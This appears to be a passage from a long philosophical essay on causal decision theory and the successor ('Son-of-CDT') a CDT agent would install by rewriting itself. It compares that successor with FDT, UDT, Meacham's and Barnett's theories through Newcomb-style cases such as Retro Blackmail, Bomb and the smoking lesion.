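0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

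In fact, a probability of just over 1 in 1,001 of being in the simulation is enough.

The predictor needn't be perfect. Suppose she tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and runs a simulation if it lands tails, which makes her right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should then give to being the simulated one. Some say 1/4, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because the agent makes one choice if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. CDT recommends taking one box on either view.

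This does help the surprised agent, since the simulated agent chooses before the prediction is made, even if it has only just heard about the boxes. The agent doesn't need an earlier commitment either. Cooper and colleagues contrast their approach with Spohn's, in which a single decision influences both the act and the prediction. In the simulation approach, the agent influences one or the other and doesn't know which.

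The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If the simulated agent wants money only for itself, it gains nothing from filling the real box. The argument also works best when the predictor runs a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to behave as it does, even a forecast that involves no simulation. That is much harder to believe than the claim that a running copy of the agent might have the agent's experiences.

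The mathematical results are also weaker than a defender of CDT would like. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT, with suitable beliefs about where the agent is, permits the policy that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It does if small changes in the agent's policy don't cause sudden jumps in what others do, and if the others randomise independently each time they act. They also prove that without the first condition, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is make CDT permit the best policy.

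Even when CDT permits the best policy, it may permit bad ones too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Cooper and colleagues model Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea for each choice and usually doing what most of them do. Dorothea therefore thinks there is a 6/7 chance that she is one of the simulations. Her expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)². CDT permits three policies, meaning that an agent who expects to follow one of them sees no reason to change.

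| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best one available, and the middle one is the worst.

If a CDT agent takes seriously the possibility that it is a simulation, this would also change what it installs at seven. Suppose a predictor scanned it at six and is running the scan to find out what it will become. The agent considering the rewrite may be that running scan, and if it thinks the chance of this is above 1 in 1,001, it will install one-boxing for early scans as well as late ones. In Retro Blackmail it will install refusal if it puts the chance that it is in the researcher's simulation above one in three, the same threshold as when a blackmailer might be reading its current program. A researcher who can forecast its behaviour without running it, and can convince it of this, would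 still get her $100 million.

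## Is the successor a new theory or a variant of causal decision theory?

An agent that rewrote itself at seven and takes one box at ten no longer follows CDT. Whether the rule it now follows is a rival to CDT or only an unusual form of it depends partly on what "Son-of-CDT" means. Some people use the name for whatever procedure a CDT agent would install, given the situations it expects to face. Others use it for one particular rule with a cutoff time.

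In the exchange about the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky called Son-of-CDT a particular algorithm that CDT agents should tend to converge on, and said it is as well defined as CDT. The critic, who had the looser meaning in mind, answered that Son-of-CDT could be literally anything, since what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects.

### A world that rewards alphabetical order

Arbital describes a being called Upsilon, who puts a million dollars in box B only for agents who choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by taking whichever comes first alphabetically. Agents who one-box for any other reason find the box empty. Arbital calls this problem unfair, but if a CDT agent at 7am expects Upsilon to inspect it later that morning, it will still adopt the alphabetical rule.

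Suppose Upsilon is stricter and pays only agents who choose alphabetically in everything they do. Let *u* be the agent's probability of meeting Upsilon, and let *L* be what it would lose elsewhere by choosing alphabetically. Alphabetical order is worth $1,000,000*u* − *L*. With any other procedure, the agent finds box B empty and can expect at most $1,000*u* from the boxes. It installs alphabetical order if *L* is less than $999,000*u*. If it thinks it has an even chance of meeting Upsilon, it will accept losses of up to $499,500 elsewhere.

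On the looser meaning, "Son-of-CDT" refers to alphabetical order in Upsilon's world and to the split rule in a world of ordinary predictors. In a world without predictors or copies, it usually refers to CDT itself, because the agent has no reason to change. The term is no more the name of a decision theory than "whatever my doctor would prescribe" is the name of a drug. Only the CDT agent that makes the choice stays the same from world to world.

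The rule with a cutoff has the form of a decision theory. Under it, the agent should find the policy that had the highest V(π) at *t* and follow it in each situation. In practice, the agent takes a prediction or a copy's move into account only where the installation affects it. Yudkowsky's claim that CDT agents converge on this rule is plausible if other agents respond only to what the successor would do. That condition fails in Upsilon's world, where a CDT agent would install something else.

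### Five tests

There is no agreed standard for when two decision rules count as the same theory. CDT itself comes in several formal versions. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, cites arguments by Joyce and Judea Pearl that these versions give the same values once the causal facts are described correctly. Causal decision theorists also disagree about some acts and have proposed different procedures for the man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, but they all still count as causal decision theorists.

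We can compare Son-of-CDT with CDT and LDT in five respects: which acts each rule recommends, what makes an act good under that rule, how its followers reason, whether a CDT agent could become a follower, and whether that follower would then modify itself.

| | CDT | Son-of-CDT with cutoff *t* | LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes taken if the scan came after *t* | Two | One | One |
| Boxes taken if the scan came before *t* | Two | Two | One |
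| What makes an act good | It has the best effects from now on | It belongs to the policy that was best to install at *t* | It belongs to the best output for the algorithm, wherever anyone runs or predicts it |
| How the agent reasons | Compares acts, using its present beliefs | Compares policies, using its beliefs at *t*, then looks up the act | Compares outputs, imagining each one everywhere at once |
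| Can a CDT agent become this? | It already is | Yes | Only if it expects no older correlations to matter |
| Would it leave itself alone? | Not if it expects Newcomb-like problems | Yes, if others care only about its behaviour | Yes, on the same condition |

The three rules agree about most everyday decisions. A participant in an early online discussion stated a condition under which CDT and UDT must give the same answers. Roughly, the world has to use the agent's strategy at most once for each situation, and always in the same order. Choosing the best policy in advance then leads to the same acts as choosing the best act at each step. Predictors break the condition because they use the strategy an extra time, before the agent acts.

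When the condition fails, Son-of-CDT disagrees with both of the others. Its disagreement with CDT is more fundamental than the one over Damascus and Aleppo. Causal decision theorists of every school hold that you shouldn't give up $1,000 when doing so has no good effects, but the successor does this when it pays the driver after reaching town, and its rule counts the payment as right.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the successor's rule is a tool for producing acts, some of them irrational, and not a claim about which acts are rational. Arbital similarly describes the causalist position as one theory of rational decisions together with a complicated irrational algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self. If that is all Son-of-CDT is, it has no criterion of rationality to compare with CDT's.

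The two procedures differ whichever view one takes. A CDT agent works only with its present beliefs, so it can forget its earlier ones, but the successor has to keep a record of what it believed and wanted at 7am on the day of the rewrite. If it meets a problem next year that it didn't work out in advance, it must use that record to determine which policy would have been best then, even when CDT would recommend the same act.

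Son-of-CDT's only special tie to CDT is that a CDT agent would turn itself into a Son-of-CDT agent, and this is weak evidence that the two are the same theory. In Upsilon's world, a CDT agent turns itself into one that chooses by alphabetical order, and nobody would call that rule a form of CDT. A programmer who thinks CDT is false could also write Son-of-CDT from scratch.

The successor's descent from CDT does explain its peculiarities. As Soares and Fallenstein note, EDT agents would also want to change themselves, but they would turn into something else. At 7am an EDT agent would install one-boxing even against the predictor who scanned it at 6am, because installing it is evidence that the box holds the million. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, whenever the scan took place. So the successor's habit of treating old scans as settled comes from CDT in particular.

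### CDT with the clock stopped

There is still a good case for calling the successor a variant. The formula for V(π) multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability under an intervention, and counts only what the intervention causes. All of this comes from CDT. In the smoking lesion problem, the successor and a CDT agent both smoke because neither smoking nor a policy of smoking causes the lesion.

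The formula differs from CDT by comparing policies instead of acts and by using a fixed time *t* where CDT uses the present, which moves forward with the agent.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a close relative, which they call an updateless variant of CDT. It picks the best of all the policies, then looks up the action that policy assigns to the present observation. They illustrate it with Counterfactual Blackmail, which is Retro Blackmail without the agent's chance to rewrite itself.

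Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays. The policy-choosing agent compares always paying, which costs $100 million, with never paying, which costs nothing because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus. So it would refuse even after seeing the virus. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as acting as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. They add that an agent that chooses policies can always copy one that reacts to what it observes, but not the other way round.

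This variant still pays in Retro Blackmail, as Son-of-CDT does. To succeed in Counterfactual Blackmail, it also has to count the researcher's forecast among the effects of its policy, so those effects must begin before she takes the code. Comparing policies doesn't settle when their effects begin, so any causal theory of this kind also needs a starting point for them.

Meacham's rule, on which agents do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, has a starting point built in. It scores each comprehensive strategy *S* by

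CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*),

where *w* runs over the ways the world might be, iu(*w*) is the value the agent initially gave to *w*, and ic(*w* : *S*) is the probability it initially gave to *w* on the supposition that it would follow *S*. The colon is a placeholder. If we read the supposition causally, we get a causal theory, and if we read it evidentially, we get an evidential one. On the causal reading, with "initially" taken to mean the first moment of the agent's life, the rule gives the advice that Son-of-CDT would give to an agent that had rewritten itself at birth.

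But Meacham stresses that his rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. It applies even to agents who never bound themselves to anything, which can change how much they end up with. Suppose a predictor scans a CDT agent at 8 a.m. and doesn't foresee that reading Meacham will convert the agent at noon. The predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The converted agent takes only that box, as it would have bound itself to do at birth, and gets nothing. If it had instead rewritten itself at noon by CDT's standard, it would have taken both boxes and left with $1,000.

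A gym membership makes the same point without a predictor. In an example from Barnett, membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join, which gains you $50. Now you can't remember whether you preregistered. If *p* is the probability that you did, joining is worth

$50*p* − $50(1 − *p*) = $100*p* − $50,

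so you should join only if *p* is at least one half. If you act as though you had followed the best plan, you may lose money because you didn't.

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, adds the agent's policy to the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, with one arrow from the policy to the prediction and another to the act. An ordinary CDT agent intervenes on the act, whereas Barnett's agent intervenes on the policy, finds that a one-boxing policy causes the box to be full, and takes one box. It does so even if it has only just heard about the boxes, because in Barnett's view choosing to one-box also means choosing to have been a one-boxer. Barnett believes this theory is equivalent to Spohn's.

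It handles the gym case without trouble because it treats two policies as different only if they disagree about the present choice. The policy you are choosing therefore doesn't include whether you preregistered, and the answer again depends on *p*.

| Theory | What it compares | When the effects begin | Which beliefs it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Acts | Now | Present ones |
| Son-of-CDT | Policies | At *t* | Those held at *t* |
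| Meacham's rule, read causally | Comprehensive strategies | At the start of the agent's life | Initial ones |
| Barnett's theory | Policies for the present problem | Before any prediction based on the policy | Present ones, with some observations set aside |

The last two columns can vary independently. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs an agent happened to have, and prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. Barnett, following Greene, objects that in Newcomb's problem it helps to reason from an earlier time, not from less evidence. A set of ideal starting beliefs also doesn't determine when a policy begins to have effects. In Son-of-CDT, the date of the rewrite determines both which beliefs the agent uses and when the policy begins to have effects.

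All four theories rely on ordinary causes, but they disagree even about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor scanned the agent at six and the agent rewrote itself at seven, Barnett's theory recommends taking one box and Son-of-CDT recommends taking two. So Son-of-CDT belongs to the same family as CDT because it uses causal counterfactuals throughout, but that doesn't make them the same theory.

### Two agents with different dates

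CDT's recommendations depend only on the agent's present beliefs, present values and available acts. Meacham treats this as the standard form of a decision rule. Two CDT agents who are alike in these three respects get the same recommendations, however different their pasts.

What an agent does under Son-of-CDT depends partly on when it rewrote itself. An agent that did so at seven o'clock and one that did so at ten respond differently to a predictor who scanned both at eight, even if they now know everything about each other's history and want the same things. New evidence won't make them respond the same way, because they already agree on the facts.

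One could say that agents that rewrote themselves at different dates follow the same theory with different dates as inputs, just as two CDT agents can have different beliefs. But then the rational choice depends on the agent's history, in particular on when somebody gave it access to its own code. The theory also doesn't determine what to do for agents that never rewrote themselves, which include every human so far. We could set the date for such agents to the present, which more or less gives us back CDT, although Newcomb Insurance shows that choosing a whole plan now can differ from choosing only the next step. If we set it to the moment of birth, we get something close to Meacham's rule.

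Meacham shows how to put a rule of this sort back into standard form. He replaces the agent's initial beliefs with an average over what it now thinks those beliefs might have been, weighted by probability, and uses its present values. We can do the same with dates. Let *h* be the agent's present probability that it rewrote itself at seven and not at ten. Against the predictor who scanned it at eight, one-boxing gains $979,000 by the seven o'clock standard and loses $1,000 by the ten o'clock standard, so the agent takes one box if

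979,000*h* > 1,000(1 − *h*), or *h* > 1/980.

Two agents with the same present beliefs, including beliefs about their own past, will now act alike. But CDT would no longer install quite this rule. At seven, the agent wants its successor to take one box from this predictor even if the successor later becomes almost certain, wrongly, that it changed at ten. So the rule that a CDT agent would choose is not always one in standard form.

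### Would the successor change itself again?

The successor never moves its cutoff, because it judges every later rewrite by the standard of 7am. The same argument applies to any other change it might consider. Suppose it follows a policy π until noon and then considers replacing itself with a program that follows π′. "Follow π until noon and π′ afterwards" is a policy that the agent already compared with all the others at 7am, so it can't score higher than π, the policy the agent chose.

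This assumes that others respond only to what the successor does. If Upsilon might turn up at noon, the best program to install at 7am may be one that turns itself into an alphabetical program when Upsilon appears. The successor will then give up its own rule, and by the 7am standard it will be right to do so.

After that it may never change back. Arbital points out that Alphabetical Decision Theory is stable too. An agent using it picks whichever theory comes first alphabetically, so it would keep its own theory over Causal Decision Theory or Logical Decision Theory, though it would switch if offered one with an earlier name. Arbital concludes that stability isn't enough to recommend a theory, just as maps that agree with one another may still be wrong about the city.

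The successor's stability also has a gap unrelated to predictors. V(π) gives no weight to situations the agent considered impossible at seven, so two policies that differ only in such a situation get the same score, even if one is disastrous there. If such a situation arises, the rule doesn't determine what the successor should do or whether it should keep its program. A CDT agent would act on what it then believed. The successor can avoid the gap only if at seven it gave some probability to everything that might happen.

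Where the successor is stable, it is stable only by its own standard. A CDT agent choosing a procedure at ten would reject the version with a cutoff at seven and install the one with a cutoff at ten. Meacham thinks his rules recommend themselves in a way that CDT doesn't, but he warns that his test of this was designed for rules in the standard form, and the same warning applies to the successor.

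### Is the cutoff arbitrary?

The defender of logical decision theories who described the woman who changed at 20 called Son-of-CDT a "strange frankenstein theory". In the defender's view, the line between the summers before and after her birthday exists only because she started with CDT. The defender also thought that once an agent has given up CDT's refusal to make things worse for no benefit, it might as well adopt UDT rather than stop at Son-of-CDT, since UDT does better and doesn't need the exception.

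Arbital's short page on the successor similarly mocks the cutoff as a moment "of magical significance". Arbital's longer introduction compares such exceptions to a theory of evidence under which we follow the usual rules about everything except Fred from accounting, whose every word we should believe.

The participant more sympathetic to CDT replied that they couldn't see what was ugly about the procedure, and that a procedure's elegance has little bearing on whether the criterion that recommends it is correct. Chess supports the second point. A good move is one that leads to the best result you can force. That criterion is simple, but the programs that find good moves are full of tables and special cases, and nobody takes this as evidence against the criterion.

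The first half is also partly right, because some of the ugliness comes from stating the rule with a date. If we state it in terms of what the installation affects, it no longer treats the two summers differently for no reason, and neither summer counts unless her friends were responding to her. The date still matters simply because the rewrite can't influence anything before it, just as a vaccine can't protect you against infections you met before the injection. A CDT agent has no reason to switch to UDT, because by CDT's standard UDT's extra feature costs the agent $1,000 whenever it meets a predictor with an old scan.

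The date explains why a CDT agent would build such a machine as a tool, but it gives the machine no reason to think that its choices are the rational ones. The comparison with Fred would be fair if somebody offered the machine's rule as an account of what is rational, claiming that old correlations are irrelevant to rational choice while newer ones matter, and that the line falls at seven this morning for one agent and at ten for another.

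The chess comparison also has a limit. Chess programs are messy because computers can't search every line of play, and with unlimited computing power a program could apply the simple criterion directly. The successor's exception would survive any increase in computing power, because it comes from CDT itself, which gives different answers at different times about what an act can influence. So the charge of arbitrariness, if it succeeds, counts mainly against CDT. Arbital makes the charge in that form, objecting that CDT needs two subjects, rational decisions and the algorithms rational agents want to run, where LDT needs only one. This overstates the problem, since the second subject is just the first applied to the choice of a program and needs no new principle. But CDT's advice about what to do does diverge from its advice about what to become, which mostly doesn't happen with LDT.

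On balance, the successor is a new procedure. It recommends acts that CDT rejects, its followers reason from a record that CDT agents don't need, and it would usually keep itself in place where CDT would replace itself. Its descent from CDT explains its exception for old scans but doesn't make it a form of CDT. A CDT agent could also turn itself into one that chooses by alphabetical order, and that rule wouldn't be a form of CDT either. Whether the successor is also a new theory of rational choice depends on whether anyone is willing to defend it as one. Logical decision theorists regard it as only partway from CDT to their own view, and a causal decision theorist can use it without believing that the acts it recommends are rational.

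## Can causal decision theory be correct if it recommends its own replacement?

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors will replace CDT if it can, and many people take this as evidence that CDT is false. Causal decision theorists generally agree that the agent should replace CDT but deny that this counts against the theory. They distinguish what makes a decision rational from how an agent should go about deciding.

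### A standard and a method

A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes a decision rational. A decision procedure is a method an agent uses to reach decisions. In the 2019 online discussion that produced the example of the woman who changed at 20, the participant more sympathetic to CDT labeled the criterion and the procedures separately. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if no other available decision would cause a larger expected gain. P_CDT is the procedure of always doing what is rational according to R_CDT. P_SONOFCDT is the successor's procedure.

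According to this participant, philosophers who defend CDT usually mean R_CDT, while AI researchers who criticise it usually mean P_CDT. People who believe R_CDT don't generally want anyone to build machines that run P_CDT, because building other machines will often have better effects.

William MacAskill draws the same distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using utilitarianism as an example. For an act utilitarian, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But someone who tried to calculate this before every act would do worse than if they followed rules such as "almost never lie" and "be kind to your friends and family". A person who has never heard of utilitarianism could in principle do the right thing every time by its standard. Some people do less good after they become convinced of utilitarianism, perhaps because others start to see them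 as people who use others.

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mix up decision procedures and criteria of rationality. He says they mostly ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility over its life if the agent ran it, which is a question about procedures, and then compare the answer with CDT and EDT, which philosophers put forward as criteria. The defender of logical decision theories in the online discussion replied that people in that camp also care mainly about the criterion. So R_CDT has a real rival in R_FDT, the claim that a decision is rational only if it is the best output for the agent's decision function, counting everything that depends on that output.

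### Theories that advise against themselves

A theory is self-effacing if it advises people to follow some other theory. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses such theories at length, mostly in connection with the view that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, which comes from that book, this view implies that the stranded traveller should turn himself into someone who keeps his promises, yet that it will be irrational for him to pay once he is safe.

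In another example, which Parfit took from Thomas Schelling, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make the man's ravings rational.

Parfit denied that a self-effacing theory, one that recommends believing some other theory, must be false. Suppose Satan ensures that believing the best theory of rationality has bad effects by that theory's own standard. Whichever theory is best will then be self-effacing, but it will still be the best theory, because Satan controls only the effects of believing it.

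Most moral philosophers take a similar view of utilitarianism, and the participant sympathetic to CDT saw no reason to be stricter with theories of rational choice. The comparison is only partly good. Utilitarians have reason to follow simple rules because calculation is slow and people make mistakes, but in Newcomb's problem the calculation is easy. They also have reason to become loyal friends, because people avoid anyone who would drop a friend whenever the sums favoured it. This is much closer to Newcomb's problem, because others respond to what you are disposed to do, and the best disposition sometimes leads to acts that are wrong by the theory's own criterion. In Parfit's example of blameless wrongdoing, Clare loves her child and so gives him a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. If the world goes better when parents love their children as Clare does, a utilitarian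 should want her to be like this and must still say that she acted wrongly.

### The premise that does the work

The participant set out the argument against R_CDT roughly as follows.

1. Over their lives, agents who use P_CDT can expect to do worse than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use the procedure with which they can expect to do best.
3. So agents should not use P_CDT.
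4. If agents should not use the procedure that matches a criterion, that criterion is not correct.
5. So R_CDT is not correct.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps, at least for agents that choose a procedure before anyone has predicted them. The conclusion then depends on step 4, which the participant called "No Self-Effacement". Without it, the argument shows only that R_CDT is the kind of theory Parfit described. Pettigrew's view that no correct theory rules out its own use is a similar premise.

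Step 4 is too strong as it stands. Upsilon, who pays only agents that choose alphabetically in everything they do, gives followers of FDT a reason to abandon FDT. In Satan's universe, the premise would rule out every criterion, including the best one. Even a philosopher who rejects CDT warns against this sort of argument, because it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything if somebody powerful enough rewards it. If a predictor gives millions to everyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, you may benefit from acquiring that belief, but it would still be false.

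A defender of FDT can restrict step 4 to fair problems, where only the agent's behaviour matters. R_CDT then fails the test and R_FDT apparently passes. Causal decision theorists dispute this notion of fairness, as they do in Retro Blackmail. Even if they granted it, they would still need a reason to accept the restricted premise, and many of them find a competing principle more convincing.

### A bomb in the box

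According to the competing principle, which the participant called "Don't Make Things Worse", a decision is irrational if it would definitely make things worse. MacAskill defends a similar principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the facts and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

MacAskill tests FDT against this principle with a case called Bomb. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs you $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote you a note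 saying that she expected you to take Right.

CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, so there would be no bomb. Let *D* be the amount you would pay to avoid burning to death, and suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

| | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once you have seen the bomb |
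|---|---|---|
| Take Left on seeing a bomb | *D* × 10⁻²⁴ | *D* |
| Take Right on seeing a bomb | $100 | $100 |

Before the prediction, Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. Once you have seen the bomb, Right is better unless you would rather burn than pay $100. FDT uses the comparison made before the prediction (the middle column), so it recommends Left even after you have seen the bomb. MacAskill finds that recommendation more implausible than the worst advice of either CDT or EDT.

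Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied to MacAskill that the middle column is the right one to use. He argued that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by its results across all the cases this process produces. In Bomb, the process almost never puts an agent who takes Left in front of a bomb. Demski compared complaining about the exception to a gambler complaining about losing a bet that was a trillion trillion to one in his favour.

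MacAskill doesn't see why an agent should care about how well it would have done in situations it isn't in. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Judged by your earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, yet you should obviously have the hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by your earlier beliefs was to eat whichever you turned out to like. This is correct, so the sandwich example doesn't count against Demski's standard. The same answer doesn't work for Bomb, because the policy that was best by your earlier beliefs recommends a different act from the one that is best now.

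A commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it will have taken Left, so if the real agent sees a bomb, the predictor has made a mistake. The real agent's response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. In that version, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, but if you care only about yourself, the chance to save somebody else $100 is no reason to risk burning.

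### Why no criterion can have everything

MacAskill's Bomb is a challenge to FDT, but it doesn't lead CDT to recommend its own replacement. The predictor is long dead, so a CDT agent never had a chance to influence her and has no reason to prepare for her. The participant sympathetic to CDT used a variant that is a problem for both CDT and FDT.

There is now one transparent box. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in it if she expects you to open it, and a bomb if she expects you not to. She is wrong once in a trillion times. You have a happy life, and you walk in and see the bomb. According to the principle Don't Make Things Worse, opening the box is irrational.

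Go back to a time before the prediction, when you can take a pill that will make you open the box whatever you see in it. Without the pill you will almost certainly find the bomb, leave it alone and go home with nothing. With the pill you can expect

$1,000,000 × (1 − 10⁻¹²) − *D* × 10⁻¹²,

which is more than nothing as long as *D* is below about 10¹⁸ dollars. The pill also causes the improvement, so R_CDT, R_EDT and R_FDT all recommend taking it.

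Now suppose a criterion satisfies Don't Make Things Worse. It rules out opening a box with a bomb in it, so the matching procedure never opens one. If the criterion also recommends taking the pill, it recommends giving up that procedure, which makes it self-effacing. A criterion can avoid this only by ruling out the pill, which means forgoing almost $1 million, even though taking the pill makes things better in expectation on every account. Few people would accept that loss, so in practice we must give up either Don't Make Things Worse or No Self-Effacement.

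The participant gave up No Self-Effacement. Blowing yourself up when you could walk away seemed deeply irrational to them, but taking the pill seemed sensible, even though it might lead you to do that. They didn't find it very odd that it can be rational to commit yourself to acting irrationally later.

Another participant doubted that the intuition is so precise. People who agree that it is irrational to make things worse will probably also agree, before they have heard of Newcomb's problem, that a rational *person* would not do it, or that it is bad policy. CDT violates these versions, since it recommends a policy on which you sometimes make things worse. If the intuition covers people and policies as well as acts, it doesn't fully support R_CDT. This weakens the case for R_CDT but doesn't turn it into a case for R_FDT, which violates all three versions.

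A third participant asked why you would want, before the prediction, something you will later find horrifying. They answered that seeing the bomb changes what you care about. You used to care about all the ways things might go, including the ones in which you find a million dollars, but now you care only about the way things have gone. On this account, R_CDT and R_FDT disagree about whether a rational agent's concern should narrow as it learns, and it isn't obvious that it shouldn't. The participant thought this made UDT less of a clear winner, since people's concerns do seem to narrow this way.

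### Does the successor earn less?

The defender of logical decision theories thought that P_CDT and P_SONOFCDT both earn less money than FDT, and that this, rather than self-effacement, was CDT's main problem. The successor also opens boxes containing bombs and pays drivers after reaching town, so it lacks the guarantee against making things worse that made CDT attractive. The defender called the combination of R_CDT and P_SONOFCDT "in a sense the worst of both worlds".

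The charge about the guarantee is accurate, but it is hard to turn into an argument against R_CDT. The argument would be that R_CDT recommends committing to P_SONOFCDT, that P_SONOFCDT sometimes makes things worse, and that making things worse is irrational, so R_CDT recommends committing to a procedure that sometimes acts irrationally. To conclude that R_CDT is false, we would have to add No Self-Effacement. But the argument already relies on Don't Make Things Worse, and the pill case shows that the two principles conflict. A causal decision theorist can agree that the successor, like the man with the robber in his house, sometimes acts irrationally.

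The charge about money depends on how we measure earnings. By a causal measure, no procedure can earn more than P_SONOFCDT for an agent choosing at the moment of the rewrite, because the agent picks whichever procedure earns the most by that measure. FDT earns more by evidential or logical measures, which count the full box an agent would find if it were a one-boxer. But someone who accepts R_CDT rejects those measures, so the participant objected that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

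The defender answered that we should look at actual average utility, since the theories define "expected utility" differently. The participant found this puzzling. R_FDT's own standard for decisions is based on expected value, and nobody thinks that a person who accepts a bad gamble and gets lucky has decided well.

This reply isn't enough by itself, because averaging over many cases removes most of the luck. The smoking lesion is a bigger difficulty for defenders of FDT. With the same payoffs and cancer rates as before, if 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, smokers end up with $207,000 on average and non-smokers with $794,000. FDT still recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion. So defenders of FDT don't accept raw averages either, and they need a way to tell which differences in wealth are due to how agents decide.

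Arbital suggests a different neutral test, which is whether an agent correctly estimates the payoff of the act it performs. Suppose a CDT agent knows that two-thirds of people take one box and uses this as its probability that the opaque box is full. It will value two-boxing at $667,667 and take both boxes, but if the predictor never errs, it will get only $1,000. An agent that noticed what it was about to do would revise its estimate to $1,000 and still take both boxes. Arbital objects that in other problems, such as the choice between Damascus and Aleppo, such revisions can cycle without settling. In Newcomb's problem they settle at once, so CDT can pass this test there without changing its advice.

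### Rachel and Irene

The best-known reply to the complaint about money is James Joyce's, which uses his story of a psychologist who rewards people he expects to refuse a thousand-dollar bill. Irene refuses the bill and is rich. Rachel takes it, and Irene asks her why she isn't rich.

Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this about herself and knew he knew it, so she was fairly sure the million wasn't in her account. The most she could get was the $1,000 she took. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice. Whichever type she is, she can't change it now, so she has no reason to leave the bill.

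In the same way, a causal decision theorist can endorse the rewrite at seven and still defend two-boxing at ten.

Arbital replies that Rachel is stuck with her type only because she thinks she is. Her type depends on what her decision algorithm outputs, and the algorithm is still computing that output while she decides. She could refuse the bill in the same sense that any of us could act differently than we do. To show that the past is no obstacle, Arbital borrows an example from Gary Drescher in which raising your hand today settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it.

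Rachel can grant all of this. But if she smokes, she also settles, in the same sense, that her brain was in a state that would lead to smoking, which is evidence that she has the lesion. LDT agents smoke anyway, so settling a fact about the past can't by itself be a reason to act. Rachel rejects the further claim that LDT needs, which is that a rational agent should take into account whatever depends on its algorithm's output, including the prediction but not the lesion.

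### Testing theories as if they were medicines

Greene defends judging decision theories by their results more carefully. Greene thinks decision theorists should work like scientists testing drugs, but with thought experiments instead of trials. In a trial, scientists vary one thing, hold fixed whatever that thing doesn't influence, and record what happens. In Newcomb's problem, there are two things one might vary.

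If the experimenter varies the act, the prediction stays fixed, and people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory, assigning it before the predictor makes her prediction, people with a one-boxing theory tend to leave with the million. On this view, two-boxers and one-boxers can agree about expected utility and causation while disagreeing about which experiment measures rationality.

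Greene's test does better than raw averages with the smoking lesion. Giving people a theory that tells them not to smoke has no effect on who has the lesion and only deprives them of the pleasure. So a successful theory recommends taking one box and smoking, as FDT does. The test applies only where people have accurate beliefs, can think without limits, and aren't rewarded or punished for holding the theory itself.

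The main reason for varying theories is that it seems odd to treat rationality as a handicap. Greene thinks that if everyone has the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. Greene also cites Schelling's game in which two people in separate rooms win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". Traditional game theory gives them no reason to prefer either, so they should match only half the time. In fact, most people say "heads", so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule players can find is a rational one, however they justify it. The example supports testing theories by results, but it doesn't support one-boxing, since a CDT agent who expects most people to say "heads" will also say "heads".

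Greene rejects the common reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene says causal decision theorists who think that rationality belongs to acts should just accept that rational agents end up worse off.

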